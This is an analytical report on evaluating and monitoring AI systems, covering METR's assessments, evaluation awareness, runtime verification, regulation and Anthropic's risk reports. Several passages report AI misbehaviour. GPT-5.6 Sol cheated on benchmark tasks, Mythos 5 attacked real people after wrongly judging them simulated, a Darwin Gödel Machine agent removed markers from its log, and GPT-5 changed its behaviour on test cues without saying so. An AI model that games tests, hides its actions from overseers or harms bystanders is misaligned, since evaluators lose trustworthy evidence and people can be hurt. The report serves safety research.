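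The scoring rule can greatly change the result, as a small example shows. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those four tasks. If these tasks alone determined the position of a curve with β = 1, the horizon would be about 7, 37 or 16 hours, respectively. METR's results differed even more, partly because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

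Each rule depends on a guess about what the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes it would have solved none of those tasks, and counting it as success assumes it would have solved them all. Discarding the attempts assumes it would have done about as well on them as on similar tasks where it did not cheat. The confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty because each one assumes a single rule. The interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates.

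The best rule for scoring cheating depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer. A customer who wants honest work has good reason to count cheating as failure, but an assessor who wants to rule out a dangerous capability does not. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* notes that models might sometimes cheat on tasks they could have solved honestly. Scoring those tasks as zero makes the model look less capable than it is.

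Even the 11.3-hour estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating, since any it missed would have counted as success. What counts as cheating can also be unclear. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes cases where agents aimed for a stated score threshold and lost marks, although they had followed the instructions. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

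METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares them to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. The data still support a rough lower limit. If METR caught most of the cheating, Sol can probably complete at least half of the tasks that take people around five hours. But the data give no useful upper limit, which an assessor needs to show that a model is below a danger threshold.

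### METR's conclusion about the Critical threshold

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was below the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this threshold if it could fully automate AI research, or if it has already made progress between model generations about five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

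METR believed that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. The time horizon could not support this conclusion, so METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The trend is reasonable evidence against the highest estimate. Sol's lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, was roughly equal to the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Horizons had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take around 18 months, but METR published its evaluation of Sol less than five months after the release of Opus 4.6. However, the trend is weakest as evidence in the case that matters most, the start of rapid self-improvement, because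 that would appear as a break in the trend.

The benchmark scores help fill this gap because they come from tests of Sol itself. Undetected cheating would also matter less here than usual because it would inflate the scores. If they were still close to those of other models, Sol's honest ability would be no higher than they suggested. The scores could be misleadingly low if OpenAI had marked cheating as failure, or if the benchmarks were too easy to separate a very strong model from an extraordinary one. The scores also came from OpenAI, the company whose model was under review.

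OpenAI reached a stronger conclusion than METR. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published alongside the models, reports that no GPT-5.6 model reached even the High threshold for self-improvement, one level below Critical. This agrees with METR's conclusion but is not independent support for it.

Later evidence makes it look correct. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its coding agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. A company with a fully automated researcher would expect much better results. But METR did not have these figures in June, and they also come from OpenAI.

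METR's step was therefore reasonable, mainly because the Critical threshold is so high. Sol could have been several times as capable as Opus 4.6 and still been well short of replacing a whole research staff. The same evidence would have been much too weak to show that Sol was below a nearby threshold. METR worded its conclusion as a belief, which suits this kind of evidence.

METR also disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of this review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

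### When a suite runs out of hard tasks

Sol's cheating undermined METR's results so much partly because the suite contained few tasks hard enough for it. An evaluator can put an upper limit on a model's ability only by finding tasks that it fails. If the model solves every task, its horizon could be anywhere beyond the longest one.

METR's results already showed this earlier in the year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, with a central estimate close to 11 hours. The upper end was so far above the central estimate because the suite had plenty of tasks that Opus 4.6 could do and few that it could not.

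METR had tried to prevent this by expanding its task suite in January 2026, since most of the tasks behind its original horizons took people eight hours or less. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the new version, METR acknowledged that the latest models already failed relatively few of the tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

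It then estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite took people that long. Five tasks give an evaluator very little information about performance at that length. If a model solves three of them, its true success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

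Saturation is a particular problem when a system keeps changing. If an agent solves 97 of the 100 tasks in a suite, an update that makes it far more capable can raise its score by at most three points. An update that only helps with the three remaining tasks can raise the score just as much, so the assessor sees almost the same result after either one. Anthropic also has this problem with its internal research tests, one of which Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly saturates, according to METR's comments quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

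An evaluator can respond by writing harder tasks, but people have to do them first to establish how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. METR now puts the doubling time of the horizon at about 3.6 months, so making the longest tasks twice as long would extend the test's usefulness by less than four months.

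### Tasks without a checkable answer

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced much longer tasks. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers. The longer suite makes it possible to measure models on this kind of work again, at least for a while.

But AI research also includes work that no program can grade, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. In one, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

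These results suggest that the models were far from replacing METR's own researchers, but they are less helpful for tracking progress. A model that almost managed to design a useful evaluation and a model that could not start would both produce nothing useful, so the test could miss a large improvement at the bottom of the scale, just as a saturated test misses improvements at the top. Finer grading would help, but it would depend more on the grader's taste.

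AI systems can also do better on tests than on useful work. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed a popular programming benchmark's automatic tests. OpenAI's agents completed just under half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, whereas the best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's checkable tasks, roughly ten times as long.

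*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap is even larger at a success rate of 80%. By its calculations, agents reach that rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is not quite fair, because METR bases its task times on generally skilled programmers, and a specialist on a familiar problem might be up to ten times faster. Speed alone would not explain gaps this large, though. An assessor therefore should not assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do 27 hours of a researcher's work. But a low success rate on messy company tasks does not show that the model lacks the ability either, since some of those tasks may have been ambiguous or impossible.

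### Good behaviour when the model suspects a test

Cheating and saturation mostly affect tests of what a model can do. In tests of how a model tends to behave, evaluation awareness (the model's suspicion that it is being tested) is often the bigger problem.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes preliminary testing of early versions of the model by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo saw no new and concerning cases of egregious misalignment, meaning seriously harmful behaviour that nobody had asked for, but the model very often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about whether the model was aligned without substantial further experiments. These would have taken too long, so it gave no formal assessment.

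Apollo's statement left open whether the model had the property. If Apollo had reported only that it found nothing alarming, many readers would have taken that as a pass. The model's remarks were not evidence of hidden bad intentions either, since a well-behaved model can also notice that a scenario looks artificial.

Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

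Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly decides that real people are simulated is dangerous even if it would never knowingly hurt anyone. The case also shows that a model can behave worse because it suspects a test, so evaluators cannot assume that a suspicious model is more dangerous in real use than its results suggest.

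### Figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has since begun to measure suspicion of being tested in its models' internal states as well as in what they write. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading those states reviewed the transcripts of automated behaviour tests. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice.

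Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of how suspicion of being evaluated changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

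This is a serious omission, because nobody can correct a test result without knowing the direction and size of the error. Suppose an assessor runs 300 tests, sees no failures, and finds that suspicion shaped the model's choices in 43% of the tests. Discarding those tests leaves 171 and raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 1% to 1.7%. That loss would be small if the discarded tests were a random sample, but they probably aren't. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that clear suspicion appeared mainly in situations such as the most extreme scenarios. The remaining tests would then provide little evidence about the situations that most worried the assessor.

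How often a model mentions a test is an even rougher guide. Mythos Preview did so about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this more to additional refusals and a new way of phrasing them than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. A model may also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes from a 2025 experiment in which METR planted false labels in some tasks it gave to OpenAI's GPT-5. The model was more likely to refuse when a label indicated a test of dangerous cyber capabilities or that the evaluator wanted a refusal, but it rarely mentioned this influence in its final answer.

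Running many different tests may not solve the problem. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that current alignment assessments are less reliable than developers make them sound, partly because many of the tests share weaknesses such as this one.

### More realistic tests and paired comparisons

One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. In a November 2026 study summarised in METR's notes, AI agents examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests to see how models recognise them as tests. Recent models are increasingly able to do this, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. Test developers can fix many of these flaws, for instance by using real code and believable company records. But later models may notice details that earlier ones missed, so a test that convinced earlier models may need to be checked again.

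Realistic tests can also cause harm. The most realistic way to find out whether an agent would attack a stranger's computer is to connect it to strangers' computers, and the incident with Mythos 5 shows why evaluators should not do that. Tests for the most harmful behaviour therefore have to be somewhat artificial.

Evaluators can also measure how much an agent's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior by running the same task with and without that suspicion. METR's false labels are one simple way to do this. Another is to tell the agent outright whether it is in a test or in real use, as *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* did with a memo placed in the agent's working environment. If an agent follows the rules in 98% of the runs it takes for tests and 90% of the runs it takes for real use, an assessor who saw only the tests would underestimate its failure rate in real use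 by a factor of five.

A clear difference like this is informative, but finding no difference is less reassuring because the model may not have believed the memo. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic has tried to avoid this problem by suppressing a model's internal signs of test awareness and then watching how its behaviour changes. This does not rely on persuading the model, but the evaluator needs access to its internal workings. The intervention may also leave some suspicion in place or disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, so evaluators need to check that they have changed only what they meant to change.

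For cheating, the simplest improvement is to publish the results under several scoring rules, as METR did. If the results all fall on the same side of a threshold, the choice of rule does not affect the conclusion, though the usual statistical error still might. With Sol, a threshold of 100 hours would have fallen between the second and third estimates, so an assessor would have had to leave open whether Sol exceeded it. To recover the missing evidence, somebody still has to repair the tasks that the model exploited and run them again, and the model may find new faults in the repaired versions.

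Evaluators can learn more from a model's written reasoning than from its scores alone. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). METR also had OpenAI complete a checklist designed to show whether the results might be misleading. Both methods rely on the developer's cooperation, and the first works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model actually makes decisions.

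METR found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and told METR, which suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have become safer or may only have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional test before release cannot determine which, since an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

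## Monitoring a system that keeps changing

Even a good pre-release test goes out of date when the system modifies itself, so assessors also need to watch the system while it runs. In runtime verification, a program called a monitor checks a record of the system's actions against a precisely stated property. The monitor doesn't need to read the system's code or weights, so it can keep working after an update changes them.

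### Three verdicts

A monitor knows only what the system has done so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), therefore use three verdicts instead of two:

- *Satisfied*, if the property holds however the record continues.
- *Violated*, if the property fails however the record continues.
- *Inconclusive*, if it could still go either way.

Suppose an agent must not delete files before a person approves the clean-up. If the agent deletes a file first, the monitor reports a violation. If the approval comes first, it reports that the property is satisfied. Until one of these happens, the verdict is inconclusive. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would be misleading, because a tester needs to know whether a property has been satisfied or could still be violated.

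The first two verdicts are final, even for a system that rewrites itself. If the agent has deleted nothing by the time a person approves the clean-up, no later version can make the claim false. After a violation, the claim about the whole sequence of versions remains false even if the developer repairs the agent, though the assessor can start a new record for the repaired version.

### Claims that a record can confirm or refute

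One emailed password refutes the claim that an agent never emails passwords, but no number of harmless emails can confirm it. The claim that the agent will eventually hand in a report is confirmed once it hands one in, but no amount of waiting can refute it.

| Claim about an agent | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| It never emails a password | No | Yes |
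| It hands in a report at some point | Yes | No |
| It deletes nothing before a person approves | Yes | Yes |
| It answers every request eventually | No | No |
| It answers every request within 24 hours | No | Yes |
| It emails no password during March | Yes, once March is over | Yes |

The claim that the agent eventually answers every request is the hardest to check. A request that has waited for a year might get an answer tomorrow, and an agent that has answered every request so far might ignore the next one. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks introduced the idea of monitorability in 2006 to describe such cases. A property is monitorable after a given record if some continuation of that record would lead to a final verdict. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) describes a monitor as pointless once no such continuation exists, because it will stay inconclusive forever.

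Properties like this are common. Bauer and colleagues tried to build monitors for 97 specifications from a collection based on real software projects. For 43 of them, the monitor could only ever return "inconclusive".

A property can also stop being monitorable partway through a record. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) uses a formula that, applied to an agent, could mean "either its second action is a backup, or it keeps making backups forever". If the second action is a backup, the property is satisfied. Otherwise, the property depends on whether the agent keeps making backups forever, which no finite record can confirm or refute.

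Whether the backup property counts as monitorable depends on how one reads Pnueli and Zaks's definition. According to *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019), the more common reading requires that a verdict remain possible after every record, while the original intent seems to have been that at least one record leads to a verdict. The backup property meets only the second, looser requirement. A vendor who advertises a property as monitorable should therefore explain which definition they mean. A program can check in advance whether a property is monitorable, but according to the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), this check is PSPACE-complete for a standard class of properties, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems discussed earlier.

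The simplest solution is usually to change the claim. If the claim sets a 24-hour deadline for answers, a single late answer violates it. If the claim about passwords covers only March, a complete record can confirm it on 1 April. The assessor then knows less about the distant future but has a claim that can be settled.

If the claim can't change, the monitor can still give a more detailed verdict. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer and colleagues divide the inconclusive verdict into "possibly violating" and "possibly conforming". An agent with an unanswered request would be possibly violating, and one that has answered every request so far would be possibly conforming.

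Treating a long inconclusive record as almost a pass makes some sense for a claim with "never", because any violation would appear at a definite moment. Bauer and colleagues give a monitorable property for which it makes no sense. For an agent, the property could be "it either reads files forever, or only reads and edits files until a person signs off". An agent that reads forever satisfies this property and one that edits forever without a sign-off violates it, but the monitor would return "inconclusive" at every step for both.

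The monitor may also observe only some of the system's actions. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for this case, including one for a property that will never be violated as far as the monitor can determine. A monitor that reads only an agent's emails can't establish that no password has left the company if the agent can also upload files. A self-modifying agent can create such a gap after monitoring begins, for example by writing a tool that sends messages through an unmonitored channel.

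### Detecting a higher failure rate

Most agents fail occasionally, so the assessor often wants to know whether failures have become more common. A standard method for detecting such an increase is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

Suppose an agent has been failing on 1% of its runs, and the assessor wants an alarm if the rate rises to 2%. CUSUM keeps a score that starts at 1. Each failure multiplies the score by 0.02/0.01 = 2, because failures are twice as likely at the higher rate. Each success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, which lowers it by about 1%. If the score would fall below 1, the monitor resets it to 1. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a chosen threshold. (The name comes from an equivalent version that adds logarithms.)

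The reset prevents an agent's past good runs from offsetting later failures. Without it, 10,000 good runs could push the score so low that hundreds of later failures would go unnoticed.

With a lower threshold, the monitor detects a real change sooner but gives more false alarms. The table shows the approximate trade-off in this example, assuming runs are independent and the score is 1 when the failure rate rises.

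| Average runs between false alarms | Threshold | Average runs to detect a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 240 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 670 |
| 100,000 | 250 | 1,230 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,450 | 1,820 |

An assessor who tolerates one false alarm per 10,000 runs needs about 670 runs to notice that the failure rate has doubled. In that time the agent fails about 13 times, compared with about seven at the old rate.

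A common approximation gives a much longer delay. At a failure rate of 2%, the logarithm of the score rises on average by

0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

per run. If the threshold is 10,000, the estimated delay is ln 10,000 / 0.0039, or roughly 2,350 runs. This threshold does guarantee an average of at least 10,000 runs between false alarms, but it is far stricter than necessary. False alarms would actually come about once every four million runs.

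Even an average delay of 670 runs before an alarm can be too long for a self-modifying system. Suppose the agent modifies itself every 500 runs, and one of these updates doubles its failure rate. By the time the alarm comes, the agent has typically modified itself again. With the stricter threshold, it has modified itself four more times. One of the later updates may have fixed the fault, or the agent may have built new tools that depend on it.

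The number of runs needed to detect a change also depends on its size. With a threshold of 28, a jump to a 10% failure rate takes about 60 runs to detect, but a rise to 1.4% takes about 2,000. Somebody also has to recognise the failures, which is harder in real use than in a test with prepared answers. If the grader catches only half of them, a rise from 1% to 2% appears in the records as a rise from 0.5% to 1%. The assessor would then need about 1,050 runs to detect the change with the same frequency of false alarms.

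### The previous version and a fixed baseline

In the example above, the monitor always compares the agent's failure rate with the original baseline of 1%. If it instead kept recalculating the baseline from the last few thousand runs, a slow rise in failures could raise the baseline too, without setting off an alarm.

Drift can get past a gate in the same way. If the gate allows each version to score up to two points lower than the one before, ten updates that each lose 1.5 points will all pass, and the total loss will be 15 points.

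Clinical researchers use the term biocreep for a gradual decline in the effectiveness of drugs approved through non-inferiority trials. These trials test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a fixed margin. A slightly less effective drug may be acceptable if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. But if each newly approved drug becomes the standard for testing the next, these small losses can add up until the latest drug barely beats a placebo.

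A fixed baseline also makes the accumulated loss much easier to detect. Suppose a system starts with a success rate of 90%. The assessor needs about 5,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 88.5%, using a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting the accumulated drop to 75% takes only about 80 runs of each.

The assessor still needs to compare each version with its predecessor, because earlier gains can hide a sudden loss. If a system improves from 80 points to 95 and then falls to 82, it is still above its original score, even though the latest update lowered its score by 13 points. A gate could require each new version to score no more than two points below its predecessor and no more than three points below the original. In the example with losses of 1.5 points, this gate would reject the third update.

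For a fair comparison, the original and current versions should attempt the same new tasks, because users may now ask for harder things than when the original was scored. The developer can keep a frozen copy of the original and give it a sample of current tasks, without letting it act on the results. If both versions do worse than before, the tasks have probably become harder. If only the current version does worse, its modifications are the more likely cause.

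Even a fixed baseline protects only what the assessor measures, as the ten-task example from Moser and colleagues shows.

### Keeping a log of changes

After an alarm, the assessor has to find out what changed, so the log needs to identify the exact version behind every run. One way is to record a hash, a short code computed from the system's files that in practice changes whenever anything in them does. The hash should also cover the agent's memory, so that it changes when the agent saves a note.

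For every modification, the log should also record:

- the version it started from and exactly what changed
- who or what proposed it, and why
- the tests it went through and their results
- who or what approved it

If an automated gate approved the change, the log should also include the gate's version. An entry such as "approved by the reviewer model" is not very informative if somebody replaced the reviewer model last week.

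CUSUM helps the assessor decide where to look in the log. The last run at which the score was 1 is a rough estimate of when the failure rate began to rise. Suppose the agent modified itself at runs 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000, the alarm sounds at run 2,170, and the score was last 1 at run 1,540. The assessor would suspect the update at run 1,500 first. The developer can go back to the version before that update while the assessor tests the versions from before and after it. Reliably distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 1,800 runs of each version, so the developer must have saved copies that still run.

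The system should not be able to edit its own log. Otherwise it could hide a harmful update, much as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents removed markers from its log.

### Changes that call for a new evaluation

Nobody can repeat a full evaluation every time an agent saves a note, so the assessor and the developer should agree in advance on which changes require one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a European think tank that studies regulation, distinguishes four kinds of change that can alter a system's risks. A developer may change the model (for instance by training it on new data), the system around it (by adding a tool), safeguards such as output filters, or the arrangements for human oversight.

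Whenever safeguards, permissions or the gate change, any property that depends on them should be evaluated again. An assessor who found that an agent can't delete files because a filter blocks every attempt doesn't know what the agent would do without the filter. For memory, it might be sensible to run a quick set of tests every night and a full evaluation after a fixed number of new entries, since many harmless notes can together produce a harmful habit.

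Some triggers come from outside the system. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and a second uses that estimate to decide when to warn staff about a patient. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the second has never been tested with the new scores and may start to miss patients who are getting worse. Nobody has modified the second system, so its change log would be empty. Its developer needs to hear about changes to any system that supplies its inputs, and about new rules, like the one that made the optimised programs unsafe in the permission experiment.

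### Setting an expiry date

Customers will often rely on a finding after the system has changed, so the assessor should state when it expires.

An assessor can set the expiry date from the risk per update. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of removing a refusal, and the assessor wants the total chance of losing it to stay below 10%. The finding can then cover ten more updates, because 0.99¹⁰ is about 90.4%, but not eleven. The true risk is rarely known, and even 80 updates in a row without a loss leave a 95% upper confidence bound of 3.7% per update. At that rate, the chance of losing the refusal would pass 10% at the third update, so those 80 updates would justify relying on the finding for only two more.

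This rule is harsh, and an assessor with a good argument that most updates can't affect the refusal could reasonably set a later date. A finding also needs a limit in calendar time, because the agent's users and surroundings change even when the agent doesn't. If one of the agreed triggers occurs first, the finding expires immediately. The property is then undetermined for the new version until somebody tests for it again, though the old result still holds for the old version.

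### The FDA's plans for changing medical devices

Medical regulators have already had to write rules for AI products that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer applying to sell a device describes future changes to it. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and if it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

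The FDA's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the modifications should be specific, and the outline of the testing protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. For example, a company that makes software for examining skin lesions might plan to retrain it on images from new cameras, and choose the test images and minimum accuracy in advance.

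The manufacturer must follow the testing protocol as well as the list of changes. According to *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), by the law firm Ballard Spahr, a change that falls outside the plan or fails its acceptance criteria needs a new submission. The plan must also state whether changes will be automatic or manual, so the FDA does not rule out devices that update themselves.

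The law behind these plans, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, includes a protection against biocreep. Many manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes.

The guidance is not binding, and few manufacturers have used the option. Only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

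### The EU's rule on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must first show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) excludes changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and included in the technical documentation.

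An unplanned change therefore doesn't always require a new assessment in the EU. If a hiring system unexpectedly rewrites a note to itself, and this affects neither its compliance nor its purpose, the provider doesn't need to reassess it. But the definition refers to "a change" and doesn't explain how to treat ten small changes that matter only in combination.

The Act is also unclear about what to do when nobody can determine the effect of a change. Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if compliance "is affected". Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance. Suppose a hiring system retrains itself in an unplanned way, and the tests are too small to show whether it now treats older applicants worse. The recital supports a new assessment, but the provider could argue that the article doesn't require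 one because nobody has shown an effect. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law, but not to override its articles. The recital's approach makes more sense for safety, because otherwise a provider could avoid a new assessment by testing less.

CERRE describes several borderline cases, including a hiring system that its users retrain on the latest twelve months of applications, and one whose vendor replaces the underlying model. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how to classify such cases. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad definition lets them make more changes later, but learning must still stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment.

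These rules are not yet fully in force. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, left Article 43(4) unchanged but postponed the high-risk requirements it depends on. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and self-modification could cause such a change.

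Both the American and the European rules work best when the provider can predict how the system will change. A company can plan to retrain a skin-lesion detector every six months, but it can't list every tool a coding agent might write for itself. It could instead specify which files the agent may edit, which tests each edit must pass, and how far performance may fall below the original version. Neither set of rules was written for such a plan, and most general-purpose agents fall outside both. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to compare the current one with.

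## Investigations of AI development inside a company

A company that uses its AI models to build their successors is a self-modifying system with people in the loop. To find out how quickly such a company is improving its models, an assessor needs information only the company has, such as test scores for unreleased models and records of how its staff use AI.

In 2026 the main dispute was over a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. As Rodriguez explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Anthropic reaches the threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

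### The February report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the whole company, including models that only its staff can use. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It was concerned that very fast AI research could upset the balance of power within and between countries, or lead to catastrophe if the AI systems involved had dangerous goals. Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could complete long software tasks to a high standard, but Anthropic considered it far from able to fully automate research.

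Much of the evidence was not public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, it included Anthropic's own research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model.

In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

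One missing answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 16 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and 15 say no while one leaves the question blank. If the company counts the blank as a no and treats the 16 as a random sample, the upper bound on the share of staff who would say yes is 17%. If the missing answer would have been yes, the bound should be 26%.

METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. That lack of reports is reasonable evidence because customers had been using the model for three months, but it would be very weak evidence for a model that the company had never released.

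METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. For example, a model that writes code and runs experiments for every researcher might double the speed of a company's research without being able to do any researcher's whole job, and a test for full automation would miss this.

### A less confident rating in August

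By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its second risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Anthropic rated the risk "low". The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this rating as unchanged, although February's summary table listed it as "very low". It also notes that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in the view because its best task-based tests had saturated. The claim that the speed-up was below a factor of two therefore depended more on judgement.

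Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did review the section on automated research. Its *Updates* page dates this review to 5 November, the same day METR published the results of a much deeper investigation.

Anthropic had put the increase in its pace of research at less than a factor of 2. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 using Anthropic's private numbers. This is technically consistent with Anthropic's figure, but nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the calculation gives no real assurance that Anthropic was below its threshold.

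### Eleven weeks of access

METR's deeper investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, ran from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could examine, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and computing power, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, but particularly sensitive topics were off limits.

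Two Anthropic researchers helped METR throughout the investigation by collecting and analysing data and commenting on the work. METR probably could not have understood the data so quickly without them, but their help made the investigation less independent of the company.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

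The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make almost two years of its earlier progress in one year.

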